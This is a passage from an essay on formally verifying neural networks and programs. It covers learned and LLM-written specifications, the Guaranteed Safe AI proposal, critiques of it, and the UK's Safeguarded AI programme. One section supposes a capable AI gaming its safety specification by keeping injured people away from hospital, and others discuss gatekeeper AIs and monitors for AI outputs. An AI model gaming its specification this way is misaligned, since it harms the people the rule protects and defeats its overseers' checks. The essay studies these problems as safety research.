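For 50,000 cases and 95% confidence, the last term is only about 0.55 percentage points. But accuracy here counts every case outside the rule's box as correct. If the box contains one case in a thousand, the rule could be wrong about every case in it and still be 99.9% accurate. This probably explains why every AutoSpec rule for radio beams passed the paper's check of these guarantees, although the rules were wrong in most cases.

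The team found real faults when they used the rules to verify a small network for predicting data rates. For some inputs with four steadily rising rates, the network predicted a sharp fall. However, they had used the same dataset to train the network and to generate the rules, so an error in the data could have affected both. Jin and colleagues admit that noisy or biased data can produce spurious specifications, and they propose filtering out the less reliable ones.

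They also compare generating specifications to training a model. Their specification is in fact a second trained model, but one with rules that a person can read. This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because few people could judge a box with limits on hundreds of radio measurements.

### Newer work on learned specifications

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that develops a method from 2019. The tool trains a decision tree on the values in one of a network's hidden layers, turns the branches into rules and passes a rule to Marabou. In an MNIST example, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, within limits set by the training pictures. But the rule concerns the last layer, which has one unit for each digit. Roughly, it requires a high value for 5 and values below certain limits for the other digits. This is close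 to how the network chooses its answer, so the proof adds little. For a rule about an earlier layer with 32 units, Marabou excluded six of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on the other three.

Gopinath and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a much larger model that matches pictures with captions. The tool used 263,168 values from one layer to find rules meant to predict whether CLIP would classify a picture correctly. The team tested these rules statistically but didn't prove them. On new pictures, the main rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, and the main rule for wrong answers was right 36% of the time. The method can therefore find rules in a large model, but these were too unreliable to serve as a specification.

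Other projects use learned concepts in different places:

- *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces pixels with a latent space, a shorter learned description of each image. A specification can then require a right turn throughout the region of that space that represents right-hand bends.
- *NeuroStrata* (2025) applies rules about traffic scenes to a network's description of the objects in a video and their relations. Its early experiments use the rules to guide training, not to prove a property.
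- *ObjectAlign* (2025) combines learned measures of visual similarity with a logical solver, to check that objects stay consistent when someone edits a video. Its formal guarantees depend on those measures, much as a proof about braking depends on g.

Cordeiro and colleagues found limits in VNN-LIB that ruled out both specification networks and activation patterns, but the 2026 version can express both. Researchers are also still interested in the original idea. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026, cites Xie and colleagues alongside newer work on statistical bounds for the errors of perception networks.

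## Language models that write specifications

Someone has to train a specification network for each new concept, which few users of a verifier could do. It would be easier to write the requirement in English and let a language model translate it. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for neural networks, using existing AI models and leaving the verifier unchanged.

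### From a sentence to a query

Their main example is the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The usual robustness template can't express this, because the beak covers different pixels in every photograph. Given a network N and one photograph x, the pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model picks out an object ("bird beak") and an operation ("occlude") from the sentence.
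2. Grounding DINO, a perception model that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, draws a box around the beak in x.
3. The user looks at the box. If the user rejects it, the pipeline stops and returns "unknown".
4. A short program writes the query below, where B(x, box) is the set of pictures that result from masking the box in x.
5. An ordinary verifier tries to prove the query or to find a counterexample.

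```
for every x′ in B(x, box):  N(x′) = N(x)
```

This is local robustness with an unusual region. The language model and Grounding DINO run before the proof begins, and only the coordinates of the box enter the query. The verification condition therefore contains one network instead of the two in the rule about stop signs. But a proof covers only a single photograph, so each new photograph needs its own box and proof.

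The second step is trivial for tables of numbers because each feature has a fixed position. For example, "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50" refers to the applicant's age, and a program can look up which input holds the age. Elboher and colleagues also sketch a version for sound, in which a model would find the seconds of a recording that contain drilling noise, but they haven't built it.

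### Boxes around the wrong thing

The team tried the pipeline on two networks. One has three layers and classifies credit risk, using a dataset of 1,000 German customers. The other is ResNet-18, an image classifier with roughly 11 million parameters, which they used to identify 200 species of bird. Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini, did the parsing, and people judged the results by hand:

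| Step | Credit data | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model names the right feature or object | 98% | 85–98% |
| Language model names the right operation | 98–100% | 95–98% |
| Pipeline locates the feature or object | 100% | 23–55%, depending on the settings |

At least one of the four settings found the object for 83% of the bird requests, but someone would have to know which one. The paper shows a counterexample for one photograph, but it doesn't report how many requests were tested or how often the verifier reached a proof.

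A query can be valid, meaning that a verifier can process it, without being faithful. Elboher and colleagues say that their framework preserves the soundness of existing verifiers, which is true for the query itself. But even with the best single setting, the box was wrong 45% of the time, and a verifier can still prove a query about the wrong pixels. The approval step should catch many of these mistakes, since anyone can see whether a box surrounds a beak, but it needs a person to check every photograph, which the ordinary robustness template does not.

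Some mistakes wouldn't show up in the box at all:

- The user asked for the bird to be classified correctly, but the query only requires the label to stay the same. The classifier is right about 75% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of photographs a proof would guarantee a wrong label.
- The language model must choose from nine operations, such as removing an object, adding noise or rotating it. "Occlude" isn't one of them. "Remove" and "add noise" are both plausible substitutes, and they lead to different queries.
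- The paper translates "younger than 50" as an age of at most 50, which includes applicants who are exactly 50.
- For the credit data, the language model returns only a feature and one of three actions (increase, decrease or change). Its answer has no place for the number 50.

Forcing every request into a fixed list is partly a design choice. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for models of physical systems. Its first step filters out requirements that the verifier couldn't check against the model, and the language models did this reliably in three test scenarios. A filter like this could send a request such as "occlude" back to the user instead of guessing.

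### Specifications for C programs

Researchers have evaluated generated specifications much more thoroughly for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Many studies use ACSL, a language for writing specifications as comments inside C code. The tool Frama-C uses Dijkstra's weakest preconditions to compute verification conditions from the code and comments, then passes them to solvers.

An ACSL "specification" contains preconditions and postconditions, which state what the program should do, but also loop invariants, which are intermediate proof steps rather than specifications in the sense used so far. Language models usually write both kinds. Frama-C checks each invariant before relying on it, so a bad guess can't make the proof unsound, as with the learned certificates for circuits. It can't check whether a postcondition is right, because it checks the code against the postcondition.

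ACSL also allows axioms, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Beyond Basic Specifications?* with a function that adds up the digits of a number. The annotations can describe digit sums with lemmas, which the verifier must prove, or with axioms, which it assumes. The axioms are shorter, but Chen and colleagues warn that a careless one can invalidate the whole verification. An axiom that implied 0 = 1, for example, would make every property provable. Each axiom that a language model writes therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

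*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) reports some of the highest success rates. The tool analyses a program's structure and lists its arithmetic operations, loops, recursive calls and possible return values. It uses this list to prompt a language model for annotations. If a function computes an average as sum / size, for example, the tool prompts the model for preconditions that prevent division by zero and overflow. Frama-C checks the annotations the model writes. The tool returns any errors to the model and repeats the process until Frama-C proves everything, progress stops or time runs out.

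They tested the tool on 604 C programs from four collections. With Gemini 3, it produced annotations free of syntax errors for 98% of the programs, and Frama-C fully proved 96%. (The paper describes the 96% once as a share of the generated specifications and once as a share of all programs, so the number of full proofs is either about 568 or about 580.) GPT-5.2 and o4-mini both exceeded 92% for valid syntax and 88% for full proofs, while Grok 4.1 produced valid syntax for only 74%. Even for Gemini 3, the best model, the structural analysis raised the rate of full proofs by about a quarter compared with a prompt that contained only the code.

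These numbers show that the annotations fit the code impressively well. AutoACSL's input never includes a statement of what the program is for, so if the program has a bug, a fully proved specification may simply describe the bug accurately.

### Ordered and empty

A specification can also be true, relevant and still useless. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list, and a language model writes this postcondition:

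```
for all positions i < j in the output:  output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

The following program satisfies it:

```
sort(input):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so a verifier would prove this program correct at once. The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same values, each the same number of times. Weaker repairs don't work, as the possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] show:

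| Output | Ordered? | Same length as the input? | Permutation of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

The third output even contains exactly the right values, 1 and 3, but in the wrong numbers. Only the last one is sorted correctly.

An automatic repair loop can turn a good specification into one of this kind. Chen and colleagues distinguish tools that rewrite an annotation after a failed proof from tools that delete it. Suppose a language model had written both clauses for the program that returns [ ]. Frama-C would prove the first clause and fail on the second. If the tool then deleted the second, only the proved clause would remain. Deletion is safe for loop invariants, or when a person has fixed the postcondition beforehand, but here it removes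 the only clause that exposed the bug.

A careful reader would probably notice the missing permutation clause. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which the next section examines, relies on people to audit specifications in this way.

### Six models and 164 tasks

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, measured the quality of specifications more directly, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. One task is to sort only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. The team's specification requires that the output is a permutation of the input, that the elements at those positions are in order, and that all other elements stay where they were. Without the permutation clause, the specification would accept [0, 6, 3, 0] as the output for [5, 6, 3, 4].

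Each of six language models received the description of a task together with a correct program, and wrote a specification for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). Proving that a whole program meets its specification was too hard to automate reliably, so the team tested the specifications on individual examples:

1. Rocq checks the syntax.
2. A language model tries to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the correct pairs of inputs and outputs, of which there are 756 per task on average.
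3. The team makes ten wrong pairs by changing operators in the correct program. If the language model can prove that the specification accepts one of these, the specification fails.

| Model | Valid syntax | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 15.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.76% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 1.83% |
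| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 1.22% |

The scores are low, but they don't measure the share of specifications that were right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, wrote all the proofs in the table. When the team gave it specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it could prove that the specifications accepted all the correct pairs for only 30.49% of tasks. Gemini's own specifications did almost as well by this measure, with 46 passes against the experts' 50. Yang and colleagues point out that a finished proof is reliable evidence about a specification, but a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

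Weak specifications hardly appeared, as every specification that passed the second step also passed the third. That is encouraging, but the third step is fairly easy to pass. Changing one operator in a sorting program, for example, will rarely make it return an empty list. The team also accepted the language model's judgment that a specification rejected a wrong pair, without requiring a proof.

About 40% of the experts' specifications contain recursive functions that Rocq can run, and the three strongest models used such functions at a similar rate. Banning them made the proofs considerably harder. For these tasks, part of the specification is already a program. (Some researchers have taken the next step and had a language model write a whole network from a specification, as in *Spec2Weights* (2026), which a later section covers.)

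### Specifications that certify a bug

Yang and colleagues gave the models correct programs, but people need verification most when they don't know whether a program is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation. One of its contest problems asks for the number of cells in a rhombus that starts as a single cell and gains a layer at each step (1, 5, 13 and so on). A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only this program, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition "result = 2n(n − 1) + 1", and Frama-C proved it immediately.

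If the programmer had forgotten the "+ 1", a language model that inferred the specification from the code would write "result = 2n(n − 1)", and Frama-C would prove that the code satisfies it. The program would then have a valid proof of correctness even though it returns 0 for a rhombus of one cell.

Given the requirement as well as the program, GPT-5.5 defined the number of cells layer by layer, as the problem does. This specification would expose the missing "+ 1", but Frama-C couldn't prove that the correct program satisfied it, because the proof needs induction, which the solvers couldn't do automatically. So it may also be harder to prove that a program meets a more faithful specification.

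The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models received each requirement and program, with their thinking modes switched off, and nobody told them which programs were faulty. For a faulty program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications for faulty programs into four main classes:

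- **Correct:** verification fails, and the specification matches the requirement.
- **Wrong:** verification fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement.
- **Weak:** verification succeeds because the specification allows too much, like the one that lacks the permutation clause.
- **Misled:** verification succeeds because the specification describes what the faulty code does.

| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
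|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

All three models produced a correct specification for about a quarter of the programs. An automatic method sorted the specifications using up to 40 test runs each, and it agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample. GPT-5.5 often wrote specifications too complex for this method, so some of its 303 unclear cases may be correct. The models might do better with thinking switched on.

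The weak and misled specifications are fewer but more dangerous, since they let a faulty program pass. Misled ones were more common for every model. To judge how much a pass is worth, we can compare how often correct and faulty programs received one:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% |

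With GPT-5.5, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass verification as a faulty one. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was only 1.6 times as likely, so a completed proof was very weak evidence that the program was correct.

An informal method, HoarePrompt, did better. It has a language model describe in English what is true at each point of a program and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, on 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. It used about four times as much text as the basic formal method and produces no proof, but it is currently more informative for checking whether a short program matches its description.

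### Tracing a failed test to a requirement

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the code's influence on the specification. In their method, RULER, the language model first derives the expected behaviour from the requirement alone. It then receives the program, writes the annotations and revises them using Frama-C's feedback. Unlike tools that stop only when a proof succeeds, RULER can stop revising while verification is still failing if a language model acting as judge rates the specification as faithful.

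Across the three models, the share of correct programs that passed rose from 18.5% to 24.3%, and the share of faulty programs with a correct specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. Almost all of these modest gains came from the revisions. Revision didn't help GPT-5.5 with faulty programs, where its number of correct specifications fell from 256 to 251. A verifier's feedback is ambiguous when the code may be wrong, because changing the specification to match the code also makes the error message disappear.

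Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, avoid this problem by testing the specification without the program under examination. Their system, VeriSpecGen, writes specifications for the proof assistant Lean. For the task of finding the most frequent element in a list, it proceeds like this:

1. A language model splits the description into separate requirements. The list must not be empty, the answer must occur at least as often as any other element, and a tie-breaking rule decides between equally frequent elements.
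2. For each requirement, the system generates inputs that the specification should reject, as well as right and wrong outputs for valid inputs. It records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. A language model writes the specification, ideally with one clause for each requirement, and Lean tries to prove that it gives the right verdict on every test.
4. When a test fails, the record shows which requirement is involved, and the language model repairs that clause.

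In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, so the tie-breaking rule makes 2 the answer. If the specification also accepts 1, the failed test points to the tie-breaking clause, and the other clauses can stay. Once all tests pass, a language model looks for new tests that the specification fails, to find missing clauses like the one about permutations.

The team measured the results on VERINA, a benchmark with its own private tests:

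| Model | One attempt | VeriSpecGen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 29.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8% | 23.0% |

VeriSpecGen makes up to 25 rounds of revision, so part of its advantage comes from the extra attempts. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the same number of rounds but could only judge its own work, it reached 72.2%, which accounts for nearly half the gain. Adding tests without splitting the description into requirements raised this to 73.8%. For the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B, both simpler methods did worse than a single attempt, scoring 27.0% and 20.9%. The split into requirements therefore seems to matter a lot.

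Yang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 14.63%. The two studies used different proof assistants, tasks and scoring rules, so neither percentage is a general measure of how well the model writes specifications.

VeriSpecGen also needs the right output for each test input. In these experiments, it got the outputs by running a program that a language model had written. If the model misread the description in the same way when writing the program and the specification, VeriSpecGen's tests would not reveal the mistake. VERINA's private tests could, which makes the measured gains more credible, but a user with a new task would have no such tests.

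### From short programs to networks

The C programs in Wang and colleagues' study average 33 lines, and contest problems usually have clearer descriptions than industrial software. Neural networks differ more fundamentally from such programs because they have no readable source code, so a tool like AutoACSL would have no meaningful loops or return values to describe in its prompt.

In the closest comparable test, the models received the requirement and the first line of a correct program, which names its inputs and output, but not the rest of the code. Of the specifications they wrote, 9.3% passed, compared with 22.7% when they received only the code. For networks, I would not put much weight on the 9.3% figure.

 

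About 86% of the failures involved programs with loops, for which the models had to guess invariants without seeing the loop. For programs without loops, 42% of the specifications passed (134 of 321). A neural network also has no loop of unknown length.

A language model that can't read the network can't copy faults from its code. It can still pick up faults from the network's behaviour, as specifications based on activation patterns can, or from the data used to train the network. Weak specifications remain just as much of a problem. For example, a network that refuses every loan satisfies the requirement that its decision must not depend on age.

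Tests are also harder to obtain. A program can supply the sorted version of any list, but someone has to label photographs and judge whether answers contain dangerous advice. Experts could also write complete specifications for the programming tasks in a few lines of logic. Nobody has a complete specification for recognising birds, so there is none for a language model to translate better than people do.

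Verifying a language model would also require a formal description of its inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof covering a whole set of prompts is feasible only if a rule describes the set. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten fragments. A language model could easily write a rule for prompts that consist of a date, but "prompts that ask for help with a weapon" still lacks a formal definition.

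## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal: specifications written by AI and audited by people

Language models write many unfaithful specifications, so someone has to check their work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a well-known proposal, describes a family of methods in which AI systems may draft the safety specification for a powerful AI and people audit the draft. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

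A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

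The verifier can provide the guarantee by checking each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, much as a shield checks each action of a car. This doesn't require a proof about the AI's weights, so the AI can have any number of parameters.

### Why "causes no harm" needs a world model

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take two tablets. Whether this does harm depends on what is in the bottle and what else the person has taken, and neither need appear in the conversation. A rule about inputs and outputs can forbid the sentence, but it can't distinguish the occasions on which the advice is harmless from those on which it is fatal. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that relate inputs to outcomes:

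```
input–output:    for every input x:
                     allowed(x, N(x))

input–outcome:   for every input x and every situation s
                 that the world model allows:
                     acceptable(outcome(s, N(x)))
```

Here N is the AI, and the world model computes the outcome. In the crosswind example, the equations for the car and the wind were the world model, and a person derived the network's input–output condition from them.

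A world model may be wrong, and the guarantee has to account for this. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is only 37% over 1,000 steps. To raise it to 99%, ε has to be about one in 100,000.

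Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft and cars. For economies or ecosystems, the paper suggests that language models could write them as programs that people can read. For some tasks, the world model is much simpler than the AI it helps to check. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays chess well. For such tasks, this is a good answer to the circularity worry. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both readably and accurately, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing a set of things each person might do and having the verifier check them all. This avoids prediction but, as with the other drivers in a traffic model, no system can pass if the set is too wide.

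### Eight levels of specification

The paper ranks ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. (The paper doesn't supply the examples in the last column.)

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions and preferences | Testers rate a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A second chatbot applies the rule "do no harm" |
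| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The ten ACAS Xu properties |
| 4 | Logic that uses learned components for human concepts | The rule about stop signs |
| 5 | Parts synthesised by AI, all audited by people | The DNA rules below, after an audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | None exists |

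Level 3 is routine in the design of automatic controllers. It can miss dangers, because a verifier checks only for those that somebody thought of and could express.

Level 4 adds concepts such as "stop sign", but a proof then inherits the mistakes of the network that defines them.

At level 5, people can read every part of the specification. For a household robot, an AI might write separate definitions of "person", "too close" and "carrying something hot", and combine them into a rule about how the robot moves. People would have to read hundreds of such definitions, though they wouldn't have to write them. But reading the parts isn't enough to find an omission, such as the missing permutation clause in the sorting example.

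At Level 6, people write the entire specification, and it covers properties such as "causes no harm" in full. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that both are hard to formalise in general. In borderline cases, reasonable people disagree about whether someone has been harmed, and a formal definition has to give an answer in each one.

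The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal ranks comprehensive handwritten specifications (level 6) above AI-generated ones (level 5). One plausible reason is that people who write a rule have to think through what it should cover, while an auditor may only consider what is already written. But the two levels differ in more than who writes the specification, because only level 6 requires comprehensive coverage. The ranking also ignores the resources each level requires, so it doesn't imply that people should write everything by hand, just as level 7 doesn't imply that they should try to formalise all human wishes.

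An accurate specification matters more as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose a specification limits hospital admissions because they usually indicate harm. A system that plans well could meet the limit by keeping injured people away from hospital. Here Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Auditing two rules for a DNA order

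"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" predicts that better AI will make specifications easier to write, and says AI could suggest specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. Such cases are especially useful to an auditor, because a concrete case is easier to judge than a formula.

One of the paper's applications is a screen for companies that make DNA to order. The screen should reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin, but accept sequences that are useful for human health, so a screen that rejected every order would fail.

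For a toy version, suppose the screen must block a single invented sequence, ATGGCCTTA. (Real sequences of concern are far longer.) An AI suggests two rules:

```
Rule A:  reject an order if ATGGCCTTA occurs in it
Rule B:  reject an order if ATGGCCTTA occurs in it or in its opposite strand
```

DNA normally has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always facing T and C always facing G. Anyone who knows one strand can write down the other by swapping the letters in each pair and reading backwards. A program now looks for an order that A accepts and B rejects, and finds this one:

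```
order:             GCTAAGGCCATTC
opposite strand:   GAATGGCCTTAGC
```

The blocked sequence doesn't occur in the first line but occupies the third to eleventh letters of the second. A biologist would see at once that both lines describe the same double-stranded molecule, and would choose rule B. An auditor who saw only rule A might well have approved it, because it looks sensible.

Other disagreements have no such answer. Suppose a third rule, C, also rejects any order that shares five consecutive letters with the blocked sequence. Rule C rejects CTGGCCTGA because it contains TGGCC, while rule B accepts it. C gives more protection against orders that differ slightly from the list, but if short fragments are harmless, it also blocks legitimate research. Somebody has to decide how many harmless orders the company should refuse, and an AI can only show the consequences of each choice.

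The comparison also requires the candidates to differ. If both original rules had ignored the opposite strand, they would have agreed on the first order, and the auditor would never have seen it.

These rules don't require a world model, because they only compare letters with a list. A dangerous sequence will pass if it isn't on the list or similar to a sequence that is. To reject everything that "could be used in the production of pathogens", the screen would need a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, and critics of the proposal have focused on that requirement.

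### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed in 2023 to avoid proofs about large networks by replacing the networks, or their most important parts, with ordinary software that people can verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that a person writes the specification, and a powerful AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small proof checker then confirms the proof.

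If the AI isn't good enough to write the program directly, Tegmark suggests training a network to do the task and then having another AI extract the algorithm it learned. He and Ziming Liu tried this on binary addition. They trained a recurrent network and used an automated method to turn it into Python code. They translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

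The algorithm is the one children learn at school, which goes through the digits from the right and sometimes carries a 1. A proof can use this loop invariant, which holds after i digits:

```
digits written so far  +  carry × 2ⁱ  =  last i digits of a  +  last i digits of b
```

For 11 + 01 (three plus one in binary), the first step writes 0 and carries 1. The left side is 0 + 1 × 2 and the right side is 1 + 1, so both equal 2. The proof involves only the code, not the network's weights, so the network could have been any size. The extraction doesn't have to be reliable either, because the proof would fail if the extracted code were wrong.

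Addition is an unusually easy case, since its complete specification is one line and any programmer could write the code without a network. In another, harder application from the 2024 paper, an AI would work out what old software was meant to do, partly from the code and partly by asking the people who rely on it, and then write a verified replacement. Without their answers, the AI could easily turn an old bug into a requirement, as language models did with faulty C programs.

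Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software but doubts that explicit code can match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People would use the code where it works well, and the remaining networks would still need some other safeguard. He seems to be right so far, since the leading language and vision systems are still neural networks. He also thinks building only question-answering tools wouldn't help much, because a user can repeatedly ask such a tool for the best next action and carry it out.

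Tegmark responds to the problem of size by arguing that most of a large language model's parameters probably store facts, which developers could move into a database. The algorithms left to verify would then be a small part of the model. This is a prediction, and even if it comes true, a proof about the algorithms won't show that the facts are correct or safe to share with everyone.

### Does the difficulty move into the world model?

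Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the 2024 proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone must now show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this argument and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the formula above, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Second, any other method of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Third, if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger to humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible.

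I find the third reply the least convincing.

 

A safety proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one to work. A dangerous AI's knowledge of the world might also be stored in its weights in a form that neither people nor a verifier could use. The reply about explicit assumptions is fair, but those assumptions can still be false. A formal model is worth the extra effort when people understand the system well, as they do a car in a crosswind. When they don't, it adds little to a careful list of threats. The paper also recommends monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup when they appear. This would help with gradual failures, but not with a harmful output that takes effect before anyone notices.

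A related objection is that physics, chemistry and biology don't provide complete rules for the systems people care about, and that nobody can measure a human body or a society in enough detail to use such rules. Supporters of provable safety reply that the fundamental laws governing everyday matter are well known, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate every detail. A weight on an ideal spring is a simple illustration. Its total energy E never changes, so

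```
E = ½mv² + ½kx²     and therefore     |x| ≤ √(2E/k)
```

where m is the mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. If E = 1 and k = 2, the weight never moves more than 1 unit from rest, however long it swings. Nobody has to calculate its path. Supporters add that engineers can design new machines specifically to make such proofs possible.

This works for machines, which people can design to make proofs easy, but not for human cells, which evolved. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a version in which the machine must verify that each DNA sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds criticises this version, saying that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a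 thousand years of progress in microbiology".

The 2024 paper proposes two versions of the DNA screen. The modest version, described as an early, achievable goal, consists of machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The objection doesn't affect these machines, because a list of sequences is enough to specify them. The ambitious version is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The objection seems decisive against this version for now.

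### Specifications that may not exist

Galois, a formal methods company, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that nobody has written a precise and coherent specification for most systems because none can be written. The exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems), and these are also the main successes of formal verification.

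Its best example is PDF, which has an official standard, many programs that read it and an enormous number of sample files. But PDF readers try to open faulty files, because users blame the program when a file won't open, and each program repairs the faults in its own way. For most files in a large collection, Galois couldn't say whether they were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification neither described how existing readers behave nor settled how they should.

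Galois's conversations with clients suggest that auditing has the same problem. When its engineers ask whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the client often doesn't know, because the situation has never come up. An AI that finds thousands of disagreements between candidate rules would produce thousands of such questions, and Galois says that even Claude can't tell people what to want.

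The objection applies mainly to complete specifications. Galois itself gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler guarantees that the programs it accepts have no memory errors, whatever else they do, as long as they use only the safe part of the language. Most properties that people have proved about neural networks are partial in the same way. The objection is much more serious for levels 6 and 7, where whoever writes the specification would have to decide what counts as harm in situations that nobody has considered.

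### What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has built

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

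By April 2025, nine teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team wanted learning agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had avoided such agents because they offered no safety guarantees, so the team planned to write safety specifications and test problems for them.

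In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would concentrate on general tools instead of specialised AI systems, because commercial AI had improved faster than expected. It cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

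Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and control systems.

The new plan puts more emphasis on human auditing. Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is funding tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, like the DNA order above. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. Another difficulty Ammann mentions is that someone who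 receives a proof needs a good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them and not a different one.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results. In a more recent version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. This is far from proving that a large neural network is safe, and ARIA doesn't promise such a proof in the new plan. It does want the tools to handle systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller for a power grid.

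### Six million lines of proof

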